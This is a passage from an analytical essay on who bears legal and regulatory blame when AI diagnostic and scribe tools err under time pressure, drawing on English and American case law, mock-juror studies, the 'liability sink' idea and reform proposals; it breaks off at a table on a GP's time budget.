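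Courts make less allowance for pressure on hospitals than for pressure on the people who work in them. In Medical Law Reports' *Bull and Another v Devon Area Health Authority* (1993), a hospital could not get a senior doctor to a mother of twins in time, and the second twin was born more than an hour after the first, with severe brain damage. The health authority argued that its resources were limited, but the Court of Appeal held it liable. Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Stretched Hospital* (2020) uses the case to encourage courts to reject this "resources defence". The Court of Appeal went further in *Robertson v Nottingham Health Authority*, where it described a hospital's duty to set up a proper system of care as non-delegable, meaning that the hospital remains responsible even if it leaves the job to someone else.

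These cases leave a gap that matters for AI, because Mustill was describing an emergency, and nobody can plan how many patients will arrive at an emergency department on a given night. Sixty scans in half an hour may instead result from a staffing plan that someone approved months earlier. A judge could reasonably make the same allowance for Bell in either case, since the hospital wrote the plan. Her two warnings are evidence that the hospital knew the risk. If the judge found that Bell was not negligent, her patient could still sue the hospital for its own failure to organise care. Patients seldom bring such claims, probably because it is usually simpler to prove that an employee was negligent and make the hospital pay for that.

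### What the UK taskforce says about AI

English courts have had few chances to apply these rules to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, set out how it expects them to do so in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It published this legal statement on 7 July 2026, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) records. The statement is not binding, but judges have adopted earlier statements by the taskforce, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*

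The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that existing law is flexible enough to deal with AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that in cases involving doctors, courts will still hear experts on what a reasonable professional would have done, and the answer will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". The term "situation-specific" leaves room for a doctor to argue that she had too little time. But a professional who does not understand a tool well enough or supervise its output properly risks being found negligent. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) also advises that using AI does not lower the standard expected of a professional.

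A doctor can also be negligent for refusing to use AI. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who, for no logical reason, does not use an effective tumour-detection system. Bell therefore might not be free to save time by switching off a tool that raised too many false alarms.

If a doctor reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong, her lawyers will argue that there was no breach. That argument is unlikely to help Ash, because her task was to read the scan whatever the tool found. It might help a doctor who used a tested dosing program and checked that the dose suited the patient.

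The taskforce also confirms that an NHS trust using AI to diagnose patients still owes them a non-delegable duty. Clyde & Co concludes that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool, and that it must choose suitable tools and train its staff. Whether the trust can then recover any damages it pays from the developer is a separate question.

Clyde & Co advises doctors who consult a chatbot to record why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Such a record would help in court. But at a minute per patient, keeping it for twenty patients would add twenty minutes to a doctor's day, and hurried doctors are the least likely to have that time.

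### Reading speed in American malpractice cases

American states word the standard of care differently, but it typically takes account of the resources available to the doctor, according to Solaiman and Cohen's *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024). A doctor in a small hospital can cite her lack of access to a specialist scanner, and a radiologist could try to argue that time is a resource too. American hospitals can also be directly liable to patients, for example for negligently selecting or supervising doctors, though the *Handbook* found no reported ruling that applied this to AI.

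Radiology Business reports that Tenet Healthcare, an American hospital company, paid $2 million in a case where the patient's lawyers accused one of its radiologists of spending too little time on the images. The case never reached a jury, so nobody knows whether the accusation would have succeeded. The ACR Bulletin, the magazine of the American College of Radiology, notes that no standard sets a reasonable reading time, and that lawyers would probably not raise the issue unless the radiologist had missed something.

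Some radiologists defend fast reading. AuntMinnie's *Is it medical negligence to interpret an image quickly?* quotes a paper arguing that an average of less than a second per image is the current standard of care for scans with many slices. At one second per image, a 300-image scan takes five minutes. That standard would protect a radiologist who reads faster than her colleagues, but Bell and Cole had only thirty seconds. The viewing software may record how long each scan was open. A patient's lawyer could use that record to show that a radiologist had no time to read the scan, and wouldn't have to show why.

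### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Juries decide many American malpractice trials, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge doctors who use AI. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published one such experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in May 2025. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) brought its figures back into the news that November.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the experiment. Researchers asked 652 people to read a short account of a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain, and 682 others to read about one who missed lung cancer. They randomly assigned the readers of each account to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI, while in the others the AI had either found the problem or missed it too, and some readers also learned the tool's error rate.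 Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met her duty of care. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

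The lung cancer case in which the AI also missed the tumour most resembles the cases of Ash, Bell and Cole. Participants judged that radiologist about as harshly as one who worked without AI. A radiologist is therefore unlikely to gain much sympathy from a jury by saying that the AI found nothing either.

When the AI had found the problem, many more participants sided with the patient. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein's explanation that people tend to think AI is magic and gets everything right. Telling participants the AI's error rate reduced the blame substantially in the brain bleed case, but by only six or seven percentage points in the lung cancer case. With about 136 people in each group, the smaller reduction could be due to chance.

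In a later study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the same research group varied how the radiologist had used the AI. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The treating doctor then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning. In the other, she read it first without the AI and again after seeing the warning, and missed the bleed both times. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after one reading and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. With samples of this size, the true difference probably lies between 11 and 33 percentage points.

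The error and the injury were the same in both versions, so participants must have given the radiologist credit for the extra reading. Reading first without the AI also helps keep her judgement independent, so the more careful method may be easier to defend, but it takes longer. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between reading time and legal risk that each practice has to weigh for itself. An employed radiologist often has no say in that decision. If her hospital allows only one reading, the hospital saves time but she loses some of her defence.

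Grayson Baird, a member of the research team, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI. If they disagree and are wrong, lawyers will use the disagreement against them, so they may order unnecessary tests to be safe.

An experiment on treatment decisions suggests that the incentive exists outside American juries too. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was in a case about a chemotherapy dose. The patient was harmed in every version of the case, but the AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected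 its advice.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, German doctors gave an average rating of 6.03 to a colleague who accepted the advice and 5.31 to one who rejected it. The colleague who rejected it also gave a nonstandard dose, so the gap may partly reflect the dose itself. A fairer comparison is between two doctors who both gave the nonstandard dose. American adults and German doctors rated the one who followed the AI's advice as more reasonable than the one who went against it, while German adults saw little difference.

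The German doctors are the more useful group for predicting what would happen in England, because judges there decide clinical negligence claims without a jury and rely heavily on expert witnesses. But the doctors came from four academic hospitals and were not acting as court experts, who would have had full medical records.

Participants read written cases, without hearing witnesses cross-examined or discussing the case with other jurors, and most real claims settle before a jury hears them. The researchers also told participants the right answer before asking whether the radiologist had been careful, which invites hindsight bias, though lawyers in a real trial would do the same. More importantly for Bell and Cole, neither radiology experiment varied how much time the radiologist had or whether she had complained about it, so the experiments do not show whether a jury would forgive an overworked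 doctor or conclude that she should have stopped.

### What a regulator would consider

A regulator can act against a doctor even if no patient was harmed, and it mainly considers whether the doctor is a risk to future patients. The best-known British case about individual blame in a failing system predates these AI tools. In February 2011 Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary. Dr Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, had treated him for most of the day. She first thought he had a stomach infection and was slow to recognise how ill he was.

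She had recently returned from maternity leave and was covering for an absent colleague. Her consultant was teaching in another city for much of the day, and a computer failure delayed blood results. Her defence told the jury about these conditions, but in 2015 it still convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, which requires a breach of duty so bad that it deserves criminal punishment.

In 2017 a medical tribunal suspended her for twelve months, taking account of the hospital's failings and her good record before and after Jack's death. The GMC appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court ordered that she be struck off, because it thought the tribunal had given too little weight to the jury's verdict. That August the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. It held that the jury's task was to decide whether she was guilty, while the tribunal's was to decide what would protect the public,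 and that the conditions on the ward were relevant to the tribunal's decision. She later returned to practice.

The case shows how little a doctor can rely on pressure as an excuse. The doctor was convicted of a crime despite the pressure she was under that day, though that pressure did help to save her career. Many doctors were alarmed because they recognised the conditions from their own hospitals, while Jack's parents thought she should never work as a doctor again. Neither reaction was unreasonable, because the hospital's failings and her own mistakes both contributed to what happened to him.

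Since 30 May 2025, new GMC guidance has explicitly included the working environment in fitness to practise decisions. Clinical Services Journal's *New GMC guidance on handling of fitness to practise concerns* explains that decision makers now consider how serious a concern is, what effect the context had, and how the doctor has responded. Context includes personal circumstances as well as the working environment. Repeated behaviour can make a concern more serious. The threshold for action has not changed, so a doctor still has to show that the pressure explains what she did.

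Under this approach the GMC would probably treat Ash more severely than a civil court would. By signing, she implied that she had read the images, which a tribunal could regard as dishonest as well as careless. The viewing software might show whether she had signed without reading them once or hundreds of times. Bell's written warnings would count strongly in her favour, though she would have to explain why she told the referring doctor that the lungs were clear. Cole could point to the same working conditions, but the GMC expects doctors to raise concerns about risks to patients, so she could face a second complaint for staying silent. It would help her if she understood this and had since reported the problem.

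### When pressure is an excuse

Lack of time excuses a missed error when no competent colleague could have done the check in the time available, the professional could not reasonably have got more time, and she was honest about what she had left undone. Suppose two of a radiologist's colleagues are ill and a motorway crash brings in twelve injured people. If she looks quickly at every scan, starts with the patients in most danger and marks her reports as preliminary, she has done her job well, even if one report contains a serious mistake.

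Time pressure reduces a professional's blame for a missed error but does not remove it if she could still have done more. A radiologist with four minutes instead of nine may not have time to examine every small shadow, but she can still open the images and compare them with the last scan. A social worker who cannot check every sentence of an AI-drafted record can still check the one that says a mother threatened her son. It is fair to judge both by whether they used the time they had to look for the errors that could do the most harm.

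A professional is separately at fault for accepting time pressure when it is routine, she knows it makes her work unreliable, and she keeps signing as if it did not. How much she can be blamed depends on her power to change things. The head of a department can refuse a list or insist that reports carry a warning, while a trainee may be able to do little more than tell her supervisor. Refusing unsafe work isn't always right, because it may leave patients with no care at all. It is nearly always right to label an incomplete check as incomplete, because the next person can then decide whether to wait, ask again or look for herself.

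For the same reason, Bell's emails will not protect her indefinitely. In the first weeks, they show that she recognised a danger and told the person who could remove it. If, a year later, she is still signing sixty clear reports in half an hour, they also show that she knew all along that those reports were worth little.

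## Whether professionals are blamed for what others control

Suppose Dr Bell's patient sues over the missed tumour. His lawyers will start with the report, because it has her name on it. They will find it harder to learn who approved the staffing plan that left her thirty seconds per scan, or who at the developer set the threshold that led the tool to miss the tumour.

In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) call a doctor who takes the legal blame in such a case a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer chip. Tom Lawton, who runs clinical AI at Bradford's hospitals, lists himself as "a potential liability sink" in the paper's statement of competing interests. The paper gives the example of a tool that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor can accept the recommendation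 or make her own decision, but she may not know that the tool is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may make her doubt her own correct judgement.

### Sinks, crumple zones and gaps

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier argued that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure and so protecting the system's reputation and its makers. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators put much of the blame on the operators, although a light on the control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

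A moral crumple zone concerns blame of any kind, while a liability sink concerns legal blame. If newspapers name a nurse after a fatal error and her hospital settles without disputing the claim, she may lose her reputation even though no court has found her at fault. A private doctor whose insurer settles quietly may keep her reputation but pay higher premiums for years.

A responsibility gap exists when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create such gaps, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what the machines do. A gap can also appear when everyone has behaved acceptably. A judge might decide that Bell could not have found the tumour in thirty seconds, that her hospital followed common practice, and that the tool worked as described in its manual, in which case the patient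 would receive no compensation.

Closing a gap in liability can create a liability sink, where professionals are blamed for what others control. A legislature that wants every patient to have someone to sue could make the professional who signs off on a decision liable for everything. If it later protected that professional without making anyone else liable, patients would again have nobody to sue.

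### Does blame exceed control?

The complaint about liability sinks rests on three premises: fair blame requires control; developers and employers control the tool, its use and the pace of work; and the professional is still the easiest person to sue or discipline. If all three are true, professionals will tend to take more blame than their control justifies.

Blame is fair only if the person had control over what happened, but liability often doesn't require that. An employer may have to pay for a mistake it took every care to prevent, and few people think that unjust, because the employer profits from the work and can insure against the loss. So it isn't automatically unfair for a doctor's insurer to pay for an error she could not have avoided. A finding of negligence is different, because it implies that she fell short of what a competent colleague would have done.

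Control also has to be usable. Lawton and colleagues give the example of Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions switched itself off less than a second before impact. The driver then had formal control of the car but no time to use it, and would probably still be liable in a country such as the UK, where liability for road accidents depends on fault. Bell had formal control of her report in much the same sense. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will give drivers in Britain protection that has no equivalent for British doctors. Once the Act is fully in force, prosecutors will not be able to charge the person in the driving seat over how a car drives itself if the government has authorised it to do so, and the car will have to give that person time to take over.

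The National Commission's principle requires understanding as well as control. This requirement is too strict if understanding means knowing how the tool works inside. But a doctor needs a way to tell when the output is likely to be wrong, and some AI tools don't provide one.

The premise that others hold control fits an employed radiologist better than some other professionals. Many British GPs are partners in their practice, so they choose the AI scribe and set the length of appointments. A solicitor who owns part of her firm is in a similar position. A doctor who consults a public chatbot that her hospital has not approved has chosen both the tool and how to use it.

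Employers don't control everything either. A hospital cannot see the data the developer used to train the tool, and it cannot decide how many people fall ill or how much money the government provides. If it has to pay for a fault in software it could not inspect, the hospital itself becomes a liability sink for the developer.

Lawton and colleagues have good reasons to think that the professional is the easiest target. A patient who sues a doctor needs evidence about one decision, and the doctor's employer has the money to pay, whereas a patient who sues a developer has to find and prove a defect in software that even experts may struggle to interpret. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against NHS hospitals in England, also thinks it "far more likely" that patients will sue the NHS organisation that treated them than the developer or manufacturer. But that prediction is about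 who will be the defendant. In England, the patient usually sues the NHS trust that runs the hospital and criticises the doctor's conduct in the claim.

Even if all three premises are true, professionals would be blamed for more than they control only if courts and regulators also ignored what other people controlled, and they do so only partly. They sometimes allow for pressure, and the GMC now explicitly considers working conditions. The few complaints about AI that have reached the health regulators do not show a pattern of unfair blame. NHS Resolution notes that no relevant case has yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians who use AI. The liability sink is therefore a plausible prediction from how the law works, but nobody has counted the clinicians it has affected.

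### How the claim moves from one party to another

The simplest route for Bell's patient is vicarious liability, the rule that an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work. He sues the trust and has to prove that Bell was negligent, but he doesn't have to prove anything about how the trust organised her work. If he wins, the state scheme pays. Under long-standing NHS policy, trusts do not recover the money from the employee.

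The route matters because it focuses the case on one person's fault. Lawton and colleagues point out that the finding against the clinician comes first even when she pays nothing. The route may also suit the trust, because settling on the basis that one radiologist misread one scan avoids an argument about why she had sixty scans to read in half an hour. That argument could also matter to the other fifty-nine patients.

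The patient could instead claim that the trust was itself negligent, for example in how it trained its staff or planned their work. Bell would then be a witness to the pressure. But the patient would need the staffing plan, her emails, evidence of how other hospitals plan such lists, and an expert to explain why this one was unsafe. He would also have to show that someone would probably have found his tumour under a safer plan. This would cost more than asking an expert to look at one scan, and he would receive the same compensation.

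A trust that has compensated a patient can try to recover part of the money from the developer. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a court can divide the cost between parties that are liable for the same damage. If the patient receives £600,000 and the judge thinks the developer should bear a third, the trust recovers £200,000. But the trust has to show that the developer was liable to the patient, which is the same problem of proof that led the patient to sue the trust instead of the developer. The trust may also have waived its right to recover anything in its contract.

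Liability therefore depends heavily on contracts. According to Mondaq's *AI Liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects companies and their customers to divide liability for AI mainly by contract, with negligence law providing the framework where there is no contract. NHS Resolution tells NHS organisations to require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover, and to set out how the organisation will recover its money after a claim. It warns that an organisation that agrees to carry the risk itself may take on additional liability. NHS guidance on AI scribes, quoted in the GP magazine Pulse, also recommends clear contracts with suppliers, while describing liability for these products as "complex and largely uncharted".

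A contract can also affect the patient's own claim. In *Sampson v HeartWise*, which reached the Alabama Supreme Court, a family brought a wrongful death claim involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Patients normally neither see nor sign such agreements. The case does not settle the law outside Alabama, but it gives developers a reason to include the same provision in their contracts.

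That sentence would probably protect a developer less well in England, where the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from using a contract term to exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. A developer could still argue that it owed the patient no duty, or that it acted reasonably, because it expected a doctor to check the output. The trust and the developer can also agree between themselves which of them finally pays.

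### Why product liability rarely helps the patient

Product liability lets injured people sue a manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. They have to show that a defect in the product harmed them. In Britain the rules are in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which was passed before hospitals bought software over the internet.

Lawton and colleagues identify several weaknesses in the Act. Software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product. If a tool does count, courts judge whether it was defective when the manufacturer supplied it, so a bad update two years later may fall outside the Act. A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. NHS Resolution adds that the law may not cover delayed harm, because claims expire ten years after the manufacturer supplied the product. A patient with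 a slow-growing cancer may not know by then that the tool failed.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects caused by updates under their control. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that the patient has excessive difficulty proving his case, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once he has shown that this is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

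The directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability to the patient because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. A developer whose defective tool hid a tumour would have to compensate the patient in full even if a radiologist should have seen it. The developer could then seek a share of the compensation from the radiologist's hospital. This is close to what critics of the liability sink want, but the directive does not apply in Great Britain. Patients and hospitals there still depend on the 1987 Act, negligence law and contracts.

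### What a doctor loses when her employer pays

The most common reply to the worry about liability sinks is that British hospital doctors don't pay negligence claims themselves, which is true of nearly all claims about their work. NHS Resolution covers even staff who use AI in ways their employer has not approved, provided they are diagnosing, treating or caring for NHS patients as part of their job. It does not pay to defend a criminal charge of gross negligence. It also does not defend doctors before the GMC, which is one reason they also join organisations such as Medical Protection.

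American doctors are more exposed. Many have their own insurance, and when an insurer pays a malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf, it must report the payment to a federal database. Hospitals must check this database before they let a doctor treat patients there, so hospitals where she later applies to work can see the settlement.

Errors can seriously harm clinicians even when no money is at stake. Lawton and colleagues describe clinicians as "second victims" of errors, who may develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, and some of whom have killed themselves. Clinicians often blame themselves when the organisation was at fault. Many recover partly by learning from the mistake and changing how they work. But a doctor who followed an AI tool's wrong recommendation may never find out why the tool made it, so the only lesson she can draw may be to stop using the tool.

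The professional can always override the AI, but this helps her only if she has a reason to think it is wrong. Lawton and colleagues argue that a doctor who cannot tell how a tool reached its answer must either treat it as a knowledgeable colleague or largely ignore it. Deciding first and consulting the tool afterwards solves the problem only when she and the tool agree. In Bell's case, the tool had marked nothing, so there was no recommendation to override.

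A more serious objection is that protecting professionals from liability would make them careless. The experiment by Skitka and colleagues gives this some support, because people who expected to account for their accuracy showed less automation bias. Evidence from malpractice law is more reassuring. In a 2019 study of American military hospitals, the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared active-duty soldiers, who could not sue over their care, with other patients, who could. Doctors gave the soldiers about 5% less intensive inpatient care, with no measurable harm to their health.

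That study also weakens the argument that liability hardly matters when the employer pays. Patients at military hospitals sue the government rather than the doctor, yet the possibility of a claim still changed what doctors did. But the researchers could measure only outcomes that show up in hospital records, and a rise in missed tumours might not have appeared for years. The study shows that shielding doctors from claims need not do great harm to patients, but it does not establish that a shield for AI errors would be safe.

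### Simulated consultations with six kinds of AI

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, report on Shared CAIRE, a British project on whether a different design would leave clinicians with more control. The project developed six models of AI support, ranging from a tool that only highlights relevant information for the clinician, through tools that recommend a treatment, to one that deals with the patient outside the consultation and leaves the clinician to approve or veto the result.

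The researchers wrote three scenarios for diabetes and three for obstetrics. In the diabetes cases the clinician had to decide whether to move a patient to insulin, and in the obstetric cases whether to advise a caesarean. Practising clinicians experienced enough to make such decisions independently each held three mock consultations with actors, using three randomly selected models out of the six. The AI was a convincing mock-up, so the researchers could control what it displayed.

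The researchers interviewed the clinicians immediately afterwards. They asked the actors what they thought of the consultation and who they thought would be responsible if a patient came to harm. A separate group of clinicians then read the transcripts and judged whether the decisions were appropriate, much as expert witnesses do in a negligence case.

Clinicians and actors agreed more than the researchers expected. Both groups worried about what happens when the AI and the clinician disagree, and everyone expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. This expectation isn't evidence of how a court would rule, but it can still affect care. A doctor who expects to be blamed either way may follow the tool to be safe or turn it off. Lawton and colleagues consider clinicians turning the tool off the greatest threat to the use of AI in healthcare.

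They mainly advise that AI tools give clinicians information, not recommendations. In the diabetes example, a tool could predict the patient's blood test results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and leave the doctor and patient to choose. The doctor would understand her decision, so it would be fairer to hold her responsible for it.

The advice is sensible for choices that depend on what the patient wants. It helps less with factual errors, because a doctor can't verify a predicted risk of heart attack any more easily than a recommendation to start insulin. It would not have helped Bell, because the tool that missed her patient's tumour already provided information by marking areas of an image, as Lawton's 2024 paper acknowledges most radiology tools do. Talking through several predictions with a patient may also take longer than accepting one recommendation, so pressure to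 save time could make the better design harder to use.

The study has other limits. The patients were actors with no illness to worry about, and a mock consultation cannot show whether anyone's health would improve. All the clinicians worked in NHS hospitals, and the researchers say they have not specifically tested whether the findings apply in other countries. The MPS Foundation, a charitable arm of the Medical Protection Society, funded the study, and the society's members would gain if developers bore more liability. Several of the researchers had also written the paper that warned of liability sinks, so they were partly testing their own idea.

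### What doctors, hospitals and manufacturers want

The Medical Protection Society published *Closing the AI liability gap* in June 2026. According to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, it mainly objects that British law does not clearly define AI systems as products, so clinicians may bear all the legal responsibility when a defective system harms a patient. The society sees a particular danger in tools that suggest diagnoses and treatment plans, but it does not want the NHS to avoid AI. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that the Department of Health and Social Care promised to review the society's recommendations.

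The American Medical Association (AMA) made broader demands in its October 2026 framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, explains that the framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework is not binding. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the AMA repeated the point in an issue brief, arguing that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and use is outside their control.

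The AMA's governing body turned these principles into lobbying policy on 9 November. It wants laws that protect physicians when a product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that it also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA also wants protection for physicians who decide not to use an AI tool or not to follow its advice.

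Together, these proposals would protect physicians whether they followed the AI or ignored it. That is reasonable if they had good grounds for their decisions. It is harder to defend if protection does not depend on those grounds, because a careless physician would then have the same protection as a careful one.

The protection depends on what it means to use a tool "as intended". Developers commonly instruct clinicians to review every output. If a doctor who lacks the time to do so has not used the tool as intended, she loses the protection when she most needs it. If she keeps the protection, she has one less reason to check. A legislature could avoid both results by protecting doctors who check as much as their working conditions allow and record what they leave unchecked, but employers would then have to be held responsible for those conditions.

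American hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how well their systems perform, Bettelheim reports, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in a "black box". AdvaMed, the trade association of device makers, wants the American regulator to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each side is partly right, because a developer can see faults that appear across many hospitals, but only the hospital can see that its radiologists have stopped opening the scans that the tool leaves unmarked.

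### What the British government has accepted

The National AI Commission treated liability as an obstacle to using AI as well as a question of fairness. Its members agreed that uncertainty about liability was a significant barrier to adoption, according to the minutes of an early meeting. techUK says its members told the MHRA, the device regulator, that unclear liability creates a "climate of fear" for both developers and the organisations that use AI.

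In September 2026 the Commission proposed a "shared-responsibility model". HTN reports that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would each have distinct duties. The Commission also asked the Department of Health and Social Care to bring together health organisations from across the UK to ensure that patients can get redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard, but it did not specify who should pay.

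The government accepted the Commission's recommendations on 6 October, according to *AI In Healthcare* (2026) by the law firm Gowling WLG. Burges Salmon reports that the MHRA's response makes stronger accountability one of ten priorities for the next year. But a patient who sued immediately after the government's acceptance would still have had to choose between proving one doctor's mistake and proving a defect in the software.

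The Commission's recommendation that contracts state who delivers which risk controls could help or harm professionals, depending on what the contracts contain. Suppose the developer of Bell's tool knows from testing that a radiologist needs nine minutes to read a scan properly alongside the tool's marks. A useful contract would commit the hospital to lists that allow nine minutes per scan, and the developer to reporting how often the tool misses tumours. A contract that only commits the hospital to "ensure that a clinician reviews every output" would also make clear who is responsible for what, but the hospital would pass this duty to Bell in a policy document and she would still have thirty seconds to read a scan.

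NHS Resolution's guidance, published to complement the Commission's work, also leaves room for professionals to be blamed for what others control. It says that clinicians should always check an AI result before making a clinical decision. It advises organisations to record which version of a tool was in use, how staff considered its output, and why they followed or overrode it. Such records could show that a tool had become less accurate, or that a radiologist had ignored a clear warning. But they would not show that she had no time to check unless the organisation also recorded how many cases were on her list.

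### Reforms that would reach an unsafe timetable

Most of these reforms address faulty software rather than an unsafe pace of work. The table compares their scope with that of the existing English rule on an employer's own negligence.

| Law or proposal | Effect on the developer | Effect on an employer that sets an unsafe pace |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Liable for defective software | None, unless it substantially modified the tool |
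| Medical Protection Society's call for product liability reform | Liable for defective software | None directly |
| AMA's November policy | Liable for defective products | Liable if it required staff to use a product that then caused an error |
| UK National Commission's shared responsibility | Duties under contracts and regulation | Depends on whether contracts and guidance cover staff time |
| English law on an employer's own negligence | None | Liable, if the patient can prove that the system of work was unsafe |

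Product liability cannot apply to the employer in Bell's case, and it may not apply to the developer either. If the manual states that the tool misses one tumour in ten and that a radiologist must read every scan in full, a tool with that miss rate performs as its maker promised, and a court may well find no defect. The harm came from using the tool in a department where nobody had time to read the scans in full. Even if Parliament extended product liability to all software, Bell's patient would probably still sue the hospital over Bell's mistake.

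The AMA's policy comes closer because it would make hospitals, health systems and insurers responsible for harmful errors from an AI product they require. But a hospital can make a tool optional while giving its staff a worklist that nobody could finish without it, and the radiologists would then officially have chosen to use it. A better test would be whether the employer planned the work on the assumption that staff would use the tool, which its budgets and schedules could show.

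California has passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027 and, unlike the usual rules about human oversight, places the duty on the employer. Whether that duty includes giving clinicians enough time depends on how regulators and courts interpret the law. A hospital might try to comply by writing a policy that staff are free to disagree with the AI, but a regulator could object that a radiologist with thirty seconds per scan has no time to form her own judgement.

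English law already allows a patient to sue an employer for an unsafe system of work, so Parliament would only need to make that claim easier to prove to reach Bell's managers. It could, for example, require hospitals to disclose, in any claim involving AI, how long staff had for each case and how long the hospital had assumed a check would take. The trust's lawyers could still argue that the pace was reasonable, but the patient would no longer have to uncover the staffing plan before questioning it.

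Medical Protection argues that responsibility should lie with those best able to control or reduce the risk. Its proposals apply that principle mainly to developers, who can fix the software. In many hospitals the person best able to reduce the risk is the manager who decides how many scans go on the list. Claimants seldom name that manager in a negligence claim, and the GMC usually has no authority over them.

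## What protected time for checks would require

To make Dr Bell's list safe, a manager would have to find out how long her checks take, plan the list around that figure, and keep other work out of the checking time. Each case has to include time for its output checks. If the hospital gave Bell two free hours every Friday, Monday's reports would reach the wards four days before she checked them. A social worker with the same arrangement would have to remember on Friday what a family told her on Monday. System audits can wait for a weekly or monthly session, because they measure how the tool and its users perform over many cases.

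The professional who signs has to do the output check, but someone else should lead the audit. If Bell led it, she would be assessing her own work, and her manager has an interest in finding that the pace is safe. In the NHS, the obvious person is the clinical safety officer. The NHS standards DCB0129, for makers of health software, and DCB0160, for organisations that use it, both require one. The officer is a senior registered clinician, trained in managing clinical risk, who has to approve the written case that the software is safe enough to use.

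The officer also oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients and the safeguard against each. For an AI tool, one likely safeguard is that a clinician reviews every output. An officer who knows that the review takes two minutes and that the schedule allows no time for it should not accept that entry. DCB0160 requires senior managers to provide sufficient resources for safety work but doesn't specify how many hours, so a trust could make one officer responsible for dozens of systems and still claim to comply.

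### The time budget

An employer can estimate what a tool really saves in a day:

net saving = cases × (minutes saved − minutes to check) − audit time

In an invented example, a GP spends six hours a day seeing 24 patients, or fifteen minutes each, including notes. An AI scribe saves her four minutes of typing per patient, but checking the draft properly takes two and a half minutes. She also spends two hours a month on audits, or six minutes per working day. Her net saving is 24 × (4 − 2.5) − 6 = 30 minutes a day.

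A manager who counts only the time saved on typing sees a saving of 96 minutes, so he cuts each slot from 15 minutes to 11 and books 32 patients. The table shows her day in minutes.

| | Before the scribe | Same patients | Net saving booked | Gross saving booked |
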